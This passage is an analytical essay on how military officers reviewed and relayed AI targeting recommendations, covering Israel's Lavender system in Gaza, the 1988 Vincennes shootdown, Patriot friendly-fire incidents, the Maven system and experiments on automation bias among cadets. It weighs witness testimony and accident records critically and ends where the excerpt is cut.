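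Lavender had marked 37,000 people at its peak, but nobody has published how many of them an officer reviewed. Another of the six, C., said that when an attack did not go ahead, officers moved straight on to the next target because they had "another 36,000 waiting". Taken literally, that would mean most of the list was still untouched. Reviewing all 37,000 people at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, which a small team could finish in a few days. At three minutes each, the shortest time in the Washington Post's account, it would take 1,850 hours.

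If B.'s "dozens" means 60 targets a day, he spent 20 minutes a day checking that they were male, at 20 seconds each. A twelve-hour shift would have allowed him 12 minutes for each target. He presumably had other work, but on these figures the number of targets alone did not force him to limit each check to 20 seconds. He said staff did fuller checks at first but stopped because they came to think the software was usually right.

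### Three minutes to five hours

The Washington Post describes more varied practice during the same period. It reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the "target factory" around the clock in the early days of the war, and that many analysts there had to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender, a task that took from three minutes to five hours. Five hours allows real intelligence work on a target, but three minutes is only enough to read a summary and look at a photograph, not to trace an informant's report to its origin.

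If all 300 soldiers had vetted only the 37,000 people Lavender flagged, three minutes per person would have taken each soldier about six hours. An hour per person would have taken about 123 hours, or ten twelve-hour shifts, and five hours per person would have taken more than 600 hours, or 51 shifts. Many of the 300 surely had other jobs, and Gospel's output also needed vetting. Still, a staff that size could have checked each person for an hour within a month or two if the army had been willing to bomb more slowly. According to B., superiors were shouting for more targets.

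The loosened corroboration rule may matter more than the minutes spent on review. Two people told the Washington Post that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, and that it cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. One of the newspaper's sources defended the first cut, saying that halving the work is acceptable in war, and objected only that people "sometimes cut all the work".

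A second human source can greatly reduce errors if it is independent. Lavender's reported accuracy gives odds of 9 to 1 that a marked man is a militant. If a human source is four times as likely to confirm a target who is a militant as one who is a civilian, one confirmation raises the odds to 36 to 1, an error rate of about 2.7 per cent, and two raise them to 144 to 1, or about 0.7 per cent. Dropping from two sources to one would then roughly quadruple the error rate, as would dropping from one to none. The multiplier of four is invented, and real informants repeat each other's rumours, so the second source would usually add less.

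The two accounts are more compatible than their headline figures make them seem. The Washington Post's range covers the vetting of both buildings and people, apparently including senior and junior targets, while the 20 seconds covers one check on junior targets. A unit could have spent hours on a commander and seconds on each of his supposed foot soldiers on the same day. One of the six officers recommended dividing time this way because he thought that in war an intelligence officer's time was worth spending only on senior men.

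Both investigations also describe software used later in the process to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. A soldier told the Washington Post that his unit had to use a formula for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, took this as the number of people present in the district and divided it by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the screen showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

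The formula can underestimate how many people remain. In a hypothetical district where 1,000 people normally live, 200 connected phones would give 20 per cent and a green light. If the owners of those phones had 150 children without phones, and another 50 adults had flat batteries, 400 people would be present and the true figure would be 40 per cent. The average also conceals differences between buildings, since one house may be full of relatives who fled the empty houses around it. The soldier thought phoning residents would have been slower but more accurate. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four digital tools the military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

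### The military's replies and its defenders

The IDF says that, in addition to the analyst's check and the officer's approval described earlier, an operational commander decides on each strike, not the intelligence officers who identify targets. It says the commander hears from several kinds of professional and must weigh the military advantage against the harm to civilians for each strike separately. This contradicts the sources who described a fixed number of permissible deaths, either 15 or 20, for any junior militant. The IDF also says that inclusion in Lavender can never by itself make someone a target.

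The military's replies mostly concern what the rules require, while the six officers mostly described what happened, so those parts of their accounts could both be true. The replies did not give a typical review time for October 2023 or directly address the 20-second figure, and the military has not published records of how long analysts spent on reviews. It also denied some factual claims outright, including the existence of a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, so the disagreement goes beyond the gap between rules and practice.

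Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, and the Israeli academic Gal Dahan argue that Lavender and Gospel do only very preliminary work. More senior intelligence officers and lawyers then examine the recommendations in a "target room", and Mimran says that they sometimes reject a target and send it back. If they do, their approval is some evidence that a target is sound. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American law blog, describes an Israeli military lawyer showing visitors a slide of the complex process for approving an air strike. The slide is evidence of how the process was designed, but little evidence of how it worked in a week when the air force was striking dozens of targets an hour. Mimran later told the Washington Post that AI was "a game-changer" for pace but that he did not think it was one for quality.

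In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) tries to reconcile the two sides. He suggests that the military correctly describes what the tools were designed for, which was organizing intelligence so that analysts could explore it, while the newspapers' sources describe how people used them after 7 October. On his account, people under pressure began confirming targets with a tool meant for finding leads. This is plausible and does not require either side to be lying, but the military's statements would still be misleading if it knew how officers were using the tools.

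Elliott's evidence for haste comes from the military's own announcements that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the air campaign, or 36 an hour. He estimates, generously in his view, that ten lawyers were available for targeting at any one time, and finds it implausible that they could review so many targets with care. On his numbers, each lawyer would have had nearly 17 minutes per target. That is much longer than 20 seconds but still short for reviewing a thick folder, though less so for a known launch site that lawyers had approved before the war. According to +972's sources, Lavender's lists were approved about ten days after these first four days, so the rate of bombing in that period is weak evidence of how officers treated Lavender.

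Cox, an academic and former military lawyer, disputes much of the article in a comment beneath it. He argues that not every target needs a lawyer's review, and that good practice in a slow counter-insurgency may be impossible in a large war. He also opposes a strict separation between intelligence staff and the operations staff who choose weapons, because he thinks the two work better together and that this makes civilians safer. He has a point about the lawyers, who are one safeguard among several. But he also recalls that his own reviews several times averted a strike that would have killed civilians, which is a reason to worry about any system that leaves such reviews out.

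Elliott replied that Israel had no troops inside Gaza on 8 October, so few of the targets could have been urgent enough to justify a shortened procedure. Neither man had inside knowledge of the Israeli target rooms. Cox also objected to relying on unnamed sources, and that objection is the most important for the subject.

### What unnamed witnesses can establish

The witnesses' anonymity is not suspicious in itself. According to the Washington Post, describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, so a serving officer could hardly give the same account under his own name. But anonymity prevents outsiders from checking where a witness worked, what he could see or whether he had a grievance, and the military cannot easily answer him case by case.

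Testimony is strongest when witnesses describe their own actions, especially ones that reflect badly on them. B. said that he contributed nothing when he approved people for bombing. Another source said that when the pace of strikes dropped, he added about 1,200 names on his own initiative to a system that tracked when people entered their homes, a decision he now regards as serious. Neither has an obvious reason to invent this. Their accounts make it likely that some officers, in some units and for some time, hardly examined the people Lavender had marked before approving them.

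The six accounts cannot show how many officers issued AI recommendations as their own orders. Six witnesses are far too few to represent hundreds of analysts, and people who talk to a critical magazine may be unusually troubled by what they saw. B. said he gave the interview partly because he thought the policy endangered Israelis in the long run. But several of the six defended parts of the practice, which witnesses who merely wanted to attack the army would be unlikely to do.

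The witnesses also disagree about dates. +972's sources said the army approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. E., one of the six, said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If both are right, the army approved the lists at about the time this bombing ended. Another source said the army added everyone Lavender had marked to the tracking systems some weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. Some witnesses may have misremembered, or they may have worked in different places. RUSI notes that Israeli targeting procedures are believed to vary between sectors and commanders, which would explain much of the disagreement.

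Both +972 and the Washington Post describe the male check, but the second account supports the first only if it comes from different witnesses. The sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether the same officer spoke to both. The reduced corroboration rule looks like the best-supported claim in the two investigations. Two people described it to the Washington Post, a third source complained about its consequences, and it is a specific fact about a rule rather than an impression of how busy people were.

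### Trust in the software and instructions to accept it

The testimony mostly describes obedience rather than misplaced trust, although people often cite the 20 seconds as an example of automation bias. The officers in +972's account knew that about one marking in ten was wrong. Their superiors had tested the software, decided that this error rate was acceptable for junior targets and told the officers not to investigate further. An officer could follow that instruction without overestimating the software's accuracy.

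One source said that with so many targets, "you know that statistically it's fine". The objection to this reasoning is moral and legal. The army chose to accept that one in ten of the men Lavender marked would be marked wrongly, and someone who trusted Lavender exactly as much as it deserved could have made the same choice. If the error rate rose when the army lowered the threshold, and nobody measured it again, then the people who set the threshold also trusted Lavender too much.

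B. does show signs of personal trust. He said that the system had "proven itself" and that he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The comparison has some merit, since grieving, angry officers might have selected worse targets than Lavender did, or might have selected fewer. He also said that the machine "did it coldly", which made the work easier, so the software seems to have relieved him of a burden as well as informed him.

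Training officers to doubt software would help if they over-trusted it, but would do little in a unit where the rule is to accept the output and a superior is demanding more names. Restoring the second human source would help even if every analyst still over-trusted Lavender, because they would have to find information it had not supplied. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told +972 Magazine that the technology was a problem but that how people used it came down to human decisions. The technology journalist Brian Merchant argued there that AI gives militaries a rationale for violence they already had in mind.

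Without Lavender or something like it, the army could not have drawn up a list of 37,000 people in a few weeks, whatever its leaders wanted. In a pseudonymous 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence division, Unit 8200, at the start of the war, called human staff a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. He wanted humans to keep making the decision to attack while the number of targets rose into the tens of thousands. With that many targets, officers can still formally make each decision while giving it a tiny share of the attention it used to get.

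### Intelligence reports without a source

The testimony closest to officers relaying AI recommendations drew much less notice than the 20-second figure. A former senior military official told the Washington Post that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts or AI systems, which made a finding hard to evaluate. Senior commanders reviewed potential targets in daily reports from the research division. An analyst could double-click to see the information behind a prediction, but the commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources.

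"Everything was treated as the same," said another former senior official, who was not sure that even the person preparing the report knew the difference. If he was right, the source of a finding could be lost without anyone concealing it. The system showed the source at a double-click, but it disappeared when somebody turned the findings into a report. The next reader could have recovered it only by asking an analyst, and would have had no particular reason to ask about one line rather than another.

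Commanders had reason to want to know which findings came from AI, because the sources of intelligence seem to have differed in reliability. The newspaper's sources described an internal audit which found that some AI tools for Arabic missed important slang, and two people said that one language tool was less accurate than a human officer would have been. Hamas members often used the word for watermelon as a code for a bomb, and early software could not tell whether a conversation was about fruit or explosives. A commander who knew that a finding came from such a tool could have asked whether an Arabic speaker had listened to the call. If the commander saw only "intercepted call refers to a bomb", there would have been no basis for trusting that finding more or less than any other.

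An unmarked report could also unfairly favour the software or count against it. For tasks such as finding disturbed soil in years of satellite images, the algorithm might well be better than a tired analyst, and a commander who distrusts computers would make worse decisions if the report were marked. Experiments can test whether officers react this way, and one has tested a replica of a targeting system on Israeli personnel. The two former officials believed the missing information mattered, but they cited no particular strike that a commander would have refused had he known it.

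The evidence on this exact point comes from at most two former officials, whom the Washington Post does not name. The newspaper presents their account as part of the history of Unit 8200 before the war, when senior officers were already arguing over the quality of AI-derived intelligence, so it may not describe the reports of October 2023 or later. In its published explanation of the targeting process, the military neither says whether a commander learns that a tool suggested the target nor denies the former officials' claim.

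These reports went up the chain, from analysts to commanders, whereas a relayed recommendation goes down it, from a commander to the people who must act. When a report leaves out that software found a house, the commander may not know, and so cannot tell the crew. An officer could then pass on an AI recommendation in good faith, and a rule requiring officers to disclose AI involvement would not help unless somebody lower in the chain had recorded it.

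Two former leaders told the Washington Post that the emphasis on technology had also weakened the unit's "culture of warning", in which even a junior analyst could go past her immediate boss and brief top commanders. They linked this to the failure to foresee the Hamas attack. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's battle plans but could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders before the attack. Other causes surely contributed to a failure that large. But if the former leaders are right about the culture, commanders were hearing less from the people most likely to tell them that a finding was doubtful, while also losing the label that might have prompted them to ask.

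### What the crews knew

The testimony includes almost nothing about the crews who carried out the strikes. The six witnesses in +972's investigation were all intelligence officers, and the Washington Post quotes no pilot or gunner on what they could tell from an order about where a target came from. B. said that the air force would come at five in the morning and bomb all the houses "that we had marked", but he did not say what the air force knew about the marking.

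Crews could have learned in general terms that AI was involved. The press release of November 2023 advertised the cooperation between the AI target factory and forces on the ground, in the air and at sea. A pilot who saw it would have known that software had proposed some of the targets, but not whether it had proposed hers. According to the Washington Post, soldiers in the field also had an app called Hunter that gave them direct access to information. It is not publicly known whether Hunter marked which entries an algorithm had produced. If it did not, a soldier using it would have been no better informed about this than the commanders with their daily reports.

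The closest available evidence is the behaviour of the intelligence officers, who were also subordinates and knew that the names came from Lavender. They had instructions to accept its output and knew its reported error rate. Some thought the targets were hardly worth a bomb, and one called them "garbage targets". By their own account, they kept approving the targets despite knowing a machine had chosen them. Their objections became public months later, through journalists.

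That is weak evidence against the idea that soldiers would refuse if they knew. The magazine found people who had taken part, and it might never have met an analyst who refused or asked for a transfer. These officers also worked in the same rooms as the superiors who were demanding more targets, shortly after an attack in which, B. said, everyone there had lost someone. A pilot with one house on her screen might react differently, or she might decide that she had no business doubting Lavender if the intelligence officers were content with it.

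## Automated advice in other operations

Investigators of military accidents can sometimes compare the data a system held with what people said about it and then ordered, which journalists in Gaza could not do. Two well-documented American cases are from 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and 2003, when Patriot missile batteries shot down two coalition aircraft. Both predate today's AI, but in each a crew decided within minutes, using information that computers had processed. The Maven Smart System, which American forces now use for targeting, is more relevant, but much less about it is public.

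### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport used by both airliners and military aircraft, for Dubai. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats nearby. The ship shot down the Airbus, with some 290 people on board, seven minutes after first detecting it on radar. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team could check the crew's memories against the ship's data tapes almost second by second.

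Aegis, the ship's combat system, tracks aircraft by radar, combines the tracks with other data and displays the result. According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, where the first missile hit it. Its transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code, replied only in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. Aegis recorded no reply in Mode II, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

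The F-14 identification came from a person. The sailor who supervised identification had set a separate indicator to read transponder replies from the area around the airport. The indicator did not follow moving aircraft automatically, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. It briefly showed a Mode II code that Iranian F-14s used, which Fogarty thought could have come from a military aircraft still on the ground. The sailor announced a possible F-14. Another operator then labelled the track "F-14" on a large screen, where the label appeared alongside the position and course that the radar had measured. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the entry into the system made the identification "positive, authoritative". The sailor's inference looked like the machine's output, which is the reverse of a relayed recommendation, where a machine's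 proposal looks like an officer's judgement.

The mistake about altitude was stranger. In the last minute or so, the sailor who updated the commanders on the aircraft reported over an internal circuit that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress rejects data that do not fit what he already believes. Fogarty also thought the sailor might have swapped the distance and altitude figures on his console, or called out distances that others heard as altitudes. When an aircraft is approaching, distances read out as "fifteen, fourteen, thirteen" can easily sound like a descent.

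The captain's chief adviser on air threats had the aircraft's altitude on a console directly in front of him but did not look at it before passing the report on. He later told the inquiry that he had worked with the people reporting and had no reason to doubt them. Captain Rogers, who was watching the gunboats, relied on the adviser in turn and ordered the launch. One officer had noticed the aircraft slowly climbing and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The inquiry does not record that the officer mentioned the climb, the one fact that contradicted the others.

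The admiral in command of the task force had also approved the engagement, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he could not check what the Vincennes told him. Fogarty listed the admiral's confidence in the captain and in Aegis among the reasons he agreed. The admiral was relying on the ship's account, and Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an F-14, but from outside it would have looked as if two senior officers and an advanced computer system had reached the same conclusion.

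After the shootdown, the Vincennes reported that it had destroyed an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. The task force passed the figures on. The tapes showed that 7,800 feet was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the plane was already falling into the sea. Without the tapes, the written record would have supported the crew's mistaken account.

Everyone in the control room knew they were working with a computer system, but the captain did not know which statements came from it and which came from colleagues who had misread or misremembered it. This is a loss of provenance without automation bias, because nobody followed a wrong recommendation from a machine. The case suggests that a label such as "AI-generated" would be too crude for many situations. It would have helped the captain more to hear who had read the altitude, and from which display.

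Those who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact that the crew assumed was hostile. It was flying towards the ship and not answering warnings, and even a climbing aircraft could have attacked. The tapes cannot show what Rogers would have done. Crowe, who put the main responsibility on Iran, also had an institutional interest in defending the crew.

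Crist sent the adviser a letter of censure for failing to check the information he passed on. Crowe had the letter withdrawn with the Secretary of Defense's agreement, arguing in part that a captain in battle cannot verify every report and must trust his team. He is right about that, which is why endorsement matters so much. But Crowe also wanted the adviser to confirm important reports that arrive just before firing, such as a report of a descent, and he wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing. Confirming the reported descent here would have taken only a glance at one console, which is much less to ask than checking everything.

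### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

*What is Human in Judgment?* repeats the common claim that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output, and offers the case as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. The Department of Defense report does not support the claim. Crowe wrote that the makers and the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which still required human judgement. The radar operators could not even tell how large the aircraft was. The first identification an operator gave the track was "unknown, assumed enemy".

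The claim may come from the Mode III code. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* calls Mode III civilian and says that Aegis detected it soon after take-off, but adds that Iranian military aircraft were known to transmit both military and civilian modes. Fogarty called Mode III the least reliable of the codes because any aircraft can send it. The reply was therefore consistent with an airliner but did not show that the aircraft was one. According to the same history, a sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule and found nothing, partly because the room was dark, Dubai was in a different time zone and the flight was late.

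Aegis therefore held evidence against an attack, mainly the steady climb, but gave no advice for the crew to reject. Several people could see the correct figure, but the captain heard the wrong one. This makes the Vincennes a better warning against relaying information through people than against human judgement, though people who want officers to defer more to software sometimes use it as the latter. A system that made a recommendation might have helped the captain, but its value would have depended on the recommendation reaching him unchanged.

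### Patriot and the coalition aircraft

Unlike Aegis in 1988, Patriot classified the objects it detected. On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the battery's display marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery's crew. Patriot had classified it by its flight path and other features, including its failure to answer a transponder query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and followed their rules for self-defence.

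The inquiry found many contributing causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, based on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The battery's crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice spotting false alarms.

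Another Patriot unit later shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, says that the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. American Patriot units fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in that phase of the war, so 18 per cent of the engagements were mistakes.

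That rate is possible even with very accurate software. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about 4 false alarms, and with 9 real missiles nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same 4 false alarms would have been less than half a per cent of the total. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and many flights never came near a Patriot battery, but the example shows why a crew could reasonably trust an alarm in one war and not in another, even if the software worked equally well in both.

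The panel also said the crews ran the system largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software. It said this would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more control by the operators, better identification equipment and better communication between air defence systems. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing, according to which officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them.

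Hawley traces the errors back to before the war, when tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and nobody covered it in the crews' training. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had encouraged users to trust it. Units practised set drills, and the Army often gave inexperienced people key positions in the control stations. Hawley calls the result automation bias, but warns against blaming the operators, who did what their training and their branch's culture had taught them. The panel was more cautious about individual causes, and said there was often too little data to establish them exactly.

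Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that the term "automation bias" applies only when a person could consult evidence against the machine's advice. They call the bias weak when the person never looks at that evidence and strong when the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a classification, no reply from the aircraft's transponder and very little outside information, so their mistake might not count as automation bias under this definition. The adviser on the Vincennes fits the weak form much better, except that he relied on two sailors instead of a machine.

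But the crew could have gained evidence by waiting. The British board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile, but a commander can set a rule in advance for how many seconds a crew may wait. Narrower criteria in the software would have helped without adding to the crew's risk, provided they still covered the missiles Iraq had.

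Jovchevski and colleagues also repeat a claim that the Patriot operators followed the system even though they had noticed it was unreliable. The public British and American summaries contain no such finding, and Hawley describes users who believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles, which suggests the opposite. The full American reports are classified, so the claim could still be true of one of the crews. That would be strong automation bias, and more worrying than what the public account describes.

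The crews knew that a machine had classified the target, because they read the screen themselves before firing and no officer had turned its output into an order that hid its source. Knowing this did not make them hesitate, because they had learned to trust the machine. Telling a pilot that software had proposed her target might not make her hesitate, for the same reason. She would also need to know how often the software was wrong in similar conditions and what kinds of mistakes it made.

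### The Maven Smart System

Aegis and Patriot monitored the sky around one ship or battery, whereas the Maven Smart System collects data from many sources for a whole headquarters. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Maven combines computer vision, which finds objects in images, with machine learning and data integration to help staff identify targets. The paper reports that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

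The paper says that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but the two numbers it gives, 20 and 2,000, show a hundredfold cut in staff. It takes the comparison from Probasco (2024) and does not define comparable performance, which could mean an equal number of targets per day or an equal rate of errors. It is also unclear how many of the 2,000 checked targets. Some may have spent their days copying coordinates between incompatible computers, and a force could cut those jobs without reducing the judgement applied to each target.

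Suppose that each group handled 80 targets a day. The older cell would have 25 people for each target, and the newer one would have four targets for each person. In a twelve-hour shift, each person in the newer cell would have three hours per target if they did nothing else, which is enough for a serious check. If the newer cell used its speed to handle 800 targets, each person would have 18 minutes per target. Whether the saving in staff leads to rubber-stamping depends on whether commanders use it to examine targets more carefully or to attack more of them.

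In the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, American commanders seem to have used AI decision support at least partly for speed. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites press reports that US Central Command used Maven extensively, and that information which once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes. It calls such support a key part of how American forces could attack thousands of targets in a short time.

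According to this account, senior commanders still made the decisions. The account does not show how long they took, how many proposals they rejected or what analysts had checked before the information arrived. A human could have approved every strike whether faster delivery gave commanders more time to think or the pace of the campaign used up all the time that Maven saved.

The reports also do not separate Maven's different uses. An analyst might find a missile launcher and use Maven to send its position to a commander, or the software might pick out the launcher in an image for an analyst to confirm. Both strikes would count as using Maven, but only the second would begin with a machine's recommendation. A total of thousands of targets therefore does not show how many AI proposed.

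American forces used Maven widely in the war, but that does not establish whether AI had any part in choosing the school that was struck in Minab, in southern Iran. An outdated record, a wrong coordinate or a mistaken analyst could each lead to a strike on a school without any error by AI. A poor choice of weapon could do the same, even if a nearby military site had been correctly identified as the target. AI could also have supplied or repeated the error at several of those stages. To assign it a role, investigators would need to know who or what first nominated the target, which images people looked at, when anyone last checked them and what the commander saw. Until such a record is public, any claim that AI did or did not choose the school would be unproven.

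The commanders who received information through Maven presumably knew that they were using it. The published account does not cover whether their screens distinguished objects that an algorithm had detected from those that an analyst had marked, or what crews learned about the targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* also mentions Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, systems that Ukraine uses to combine battlefield data and recommend actions, but it does not cover what the people who carry out those recommendations know about their origin.

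### What accident records leave out

The 18 per cent figure for mistaken engagements does not measure how often Patriot crews accepted bad advice, because investigations usually begin when something has gone badly wrong. If a crew had doubted a false alarm and held fire, the aircraft would have landed and there would have been no board of inquiry. Suppose crews faced 20 false alarms in the war, rejected 18 and fired on 2. They would have caught 90 per cent of the errors. If they had faced only 2 and fired on both, they would have caught none, but the accident record would be the same.

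The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft as the Vincennes. Some of the frigate's crew thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca and said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing this. The captain of the Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of where it would pass his ship. Investigators collected these statements only because the Vincennes fired, and without them there would be no evidence that another crew with similar data had reached a better answer.

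Near misses are recorded when an outsider complains. In June 1988, the USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged an airliner landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and almost collided with another airliner, and air traffic controllers filed a formal protest. The ship had not fired, so without the protest the episode might have been counted as a successful warning.

Even a thorough inquiry depends on what the machines recorded. The Vincennes tapes preserved the airliner's altitude but not what the captain and his main advisers did at their own displays, so investigators could establish that the system had the correct altitude but not what each man had looked at. Today's software could log every screen an officer opens and for how long, but investigators could not tell from the log whether he understood what he saw.

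Mistaken attacks on ground targets are harder to discover than attacks on friendly aircraft. Britain knew at once that a Tornado was missing, and its board could examine the wreckage. When a force bombs a family's house that software wrongly marked as a rocket store, it has no losses of its own to reveal the mistake. A force that judged its software by confirmed errors would therefore tend to find it more reliable against houses than against aircraft, whatever the true error rates.

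CSET recommends that units appoint officers to document flaws in AI systems and mistakes by their users, much as the armed services already report mishaps. The record would be far more useful if it also included rejected recommendations, with the reason for each rejection and what the target turned out to be. An army could then begin to estimate how many wrong recommendations its officers catch. It would still miss the errors that nobody noticed, so some researchers plant known mistakes and count how many officers find.

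## Experiments on how officers and cadets use AI advice

Psychologists planted mistakes in automated advice long before armed forces used AI. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the volunteers were 80 students, half of whom flew with an automated aid. The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do, and was very reliable but not perfect. The students who had only their instruments did better than those with the aid. Papers on later military experiments cite this study as a starting point.

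There is much less research on military personnel, and it is more recent. Most of it tests cadets, who are still training to be officers, on tasks that last a few minutes. The results suggest only that cadets mostly resist wrong advice when they can see the evidence for themselves.

### The aircraft-identification task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz is a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Kahn is the analyst who has written about fighter pilots and their flight computers. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds.

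In each timed round, the participant gave a first answer and then saw a recommendation from a supposed team member. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it. In about one round in nine, no recommendation came and the first answer stood.

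The first answer is the useful part of this design because it records what people thought before they saw the advice, which nobody knows about the officers in Gaza.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimate that people with the lowest scores switched after AI advice in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for people with a modest background and 16 per cent for those with the highest scores. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this view, someone who has read a few articles about AI is impressed by it but has not yet learned where it fails.

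The top of the curve is the least certain part, because the 16 per cent applies to very few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Switching also does not always mean over-reliance, because it includes people who correct a mistake after good advice as well as people who give up a right answer. Horowitz and Kahn offer some evidence about how well people switched. Among those who had done badly in practice, accuracy when they took or resisted advice rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 with more background in AI.

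It is harder to say who relied on the advice too much. Participants did not know that the recommendations were right only about half the time, and would have ignored them all if they had. Many could barely do the task alone. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. It is sensible for someone who is guessing to defer to an adviser they believe to be well tested.

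### The West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* repeats the task with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Kahn and Horowitz wrote it with Laura Resnick Samotin of the academy. They ran the survey in May 2025, inviting all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 44.6 per cent completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

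Each cadet had ten trials, with seven or ten seconds to identify the aircraft in each. The first five were easier because enough of the aircraft was visible to work out the right answer. In some of the harder trials, one of the three features was completely hidden, so cadets could not check the advice. The main comparison therefore uses only the easier trials in which the advice came from an AI system.

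| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| People | 236 | 702 |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI advice was right ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice, in trials with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. About half the advice was wrong, so the error rate on trials with wrong advice was roughly double. The paper's statistical model, which uses only those trials and adjusts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, gives a rate of switching to the wrong advice of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The margins of error are wide, at 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for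 cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for civilians, but they do not overlap.

### Participants who already agreed with the advice

The aversion figures have a more serious problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes its test as covering cases in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the reported count is too high for that. The 236 cadets had 1,180 easier trials in total, and AI advice should have appeared in four-ninths of them, or about 524. The reported count of 516 is so close to 524 that it must include trials in which the cadet and the AI already agreed.

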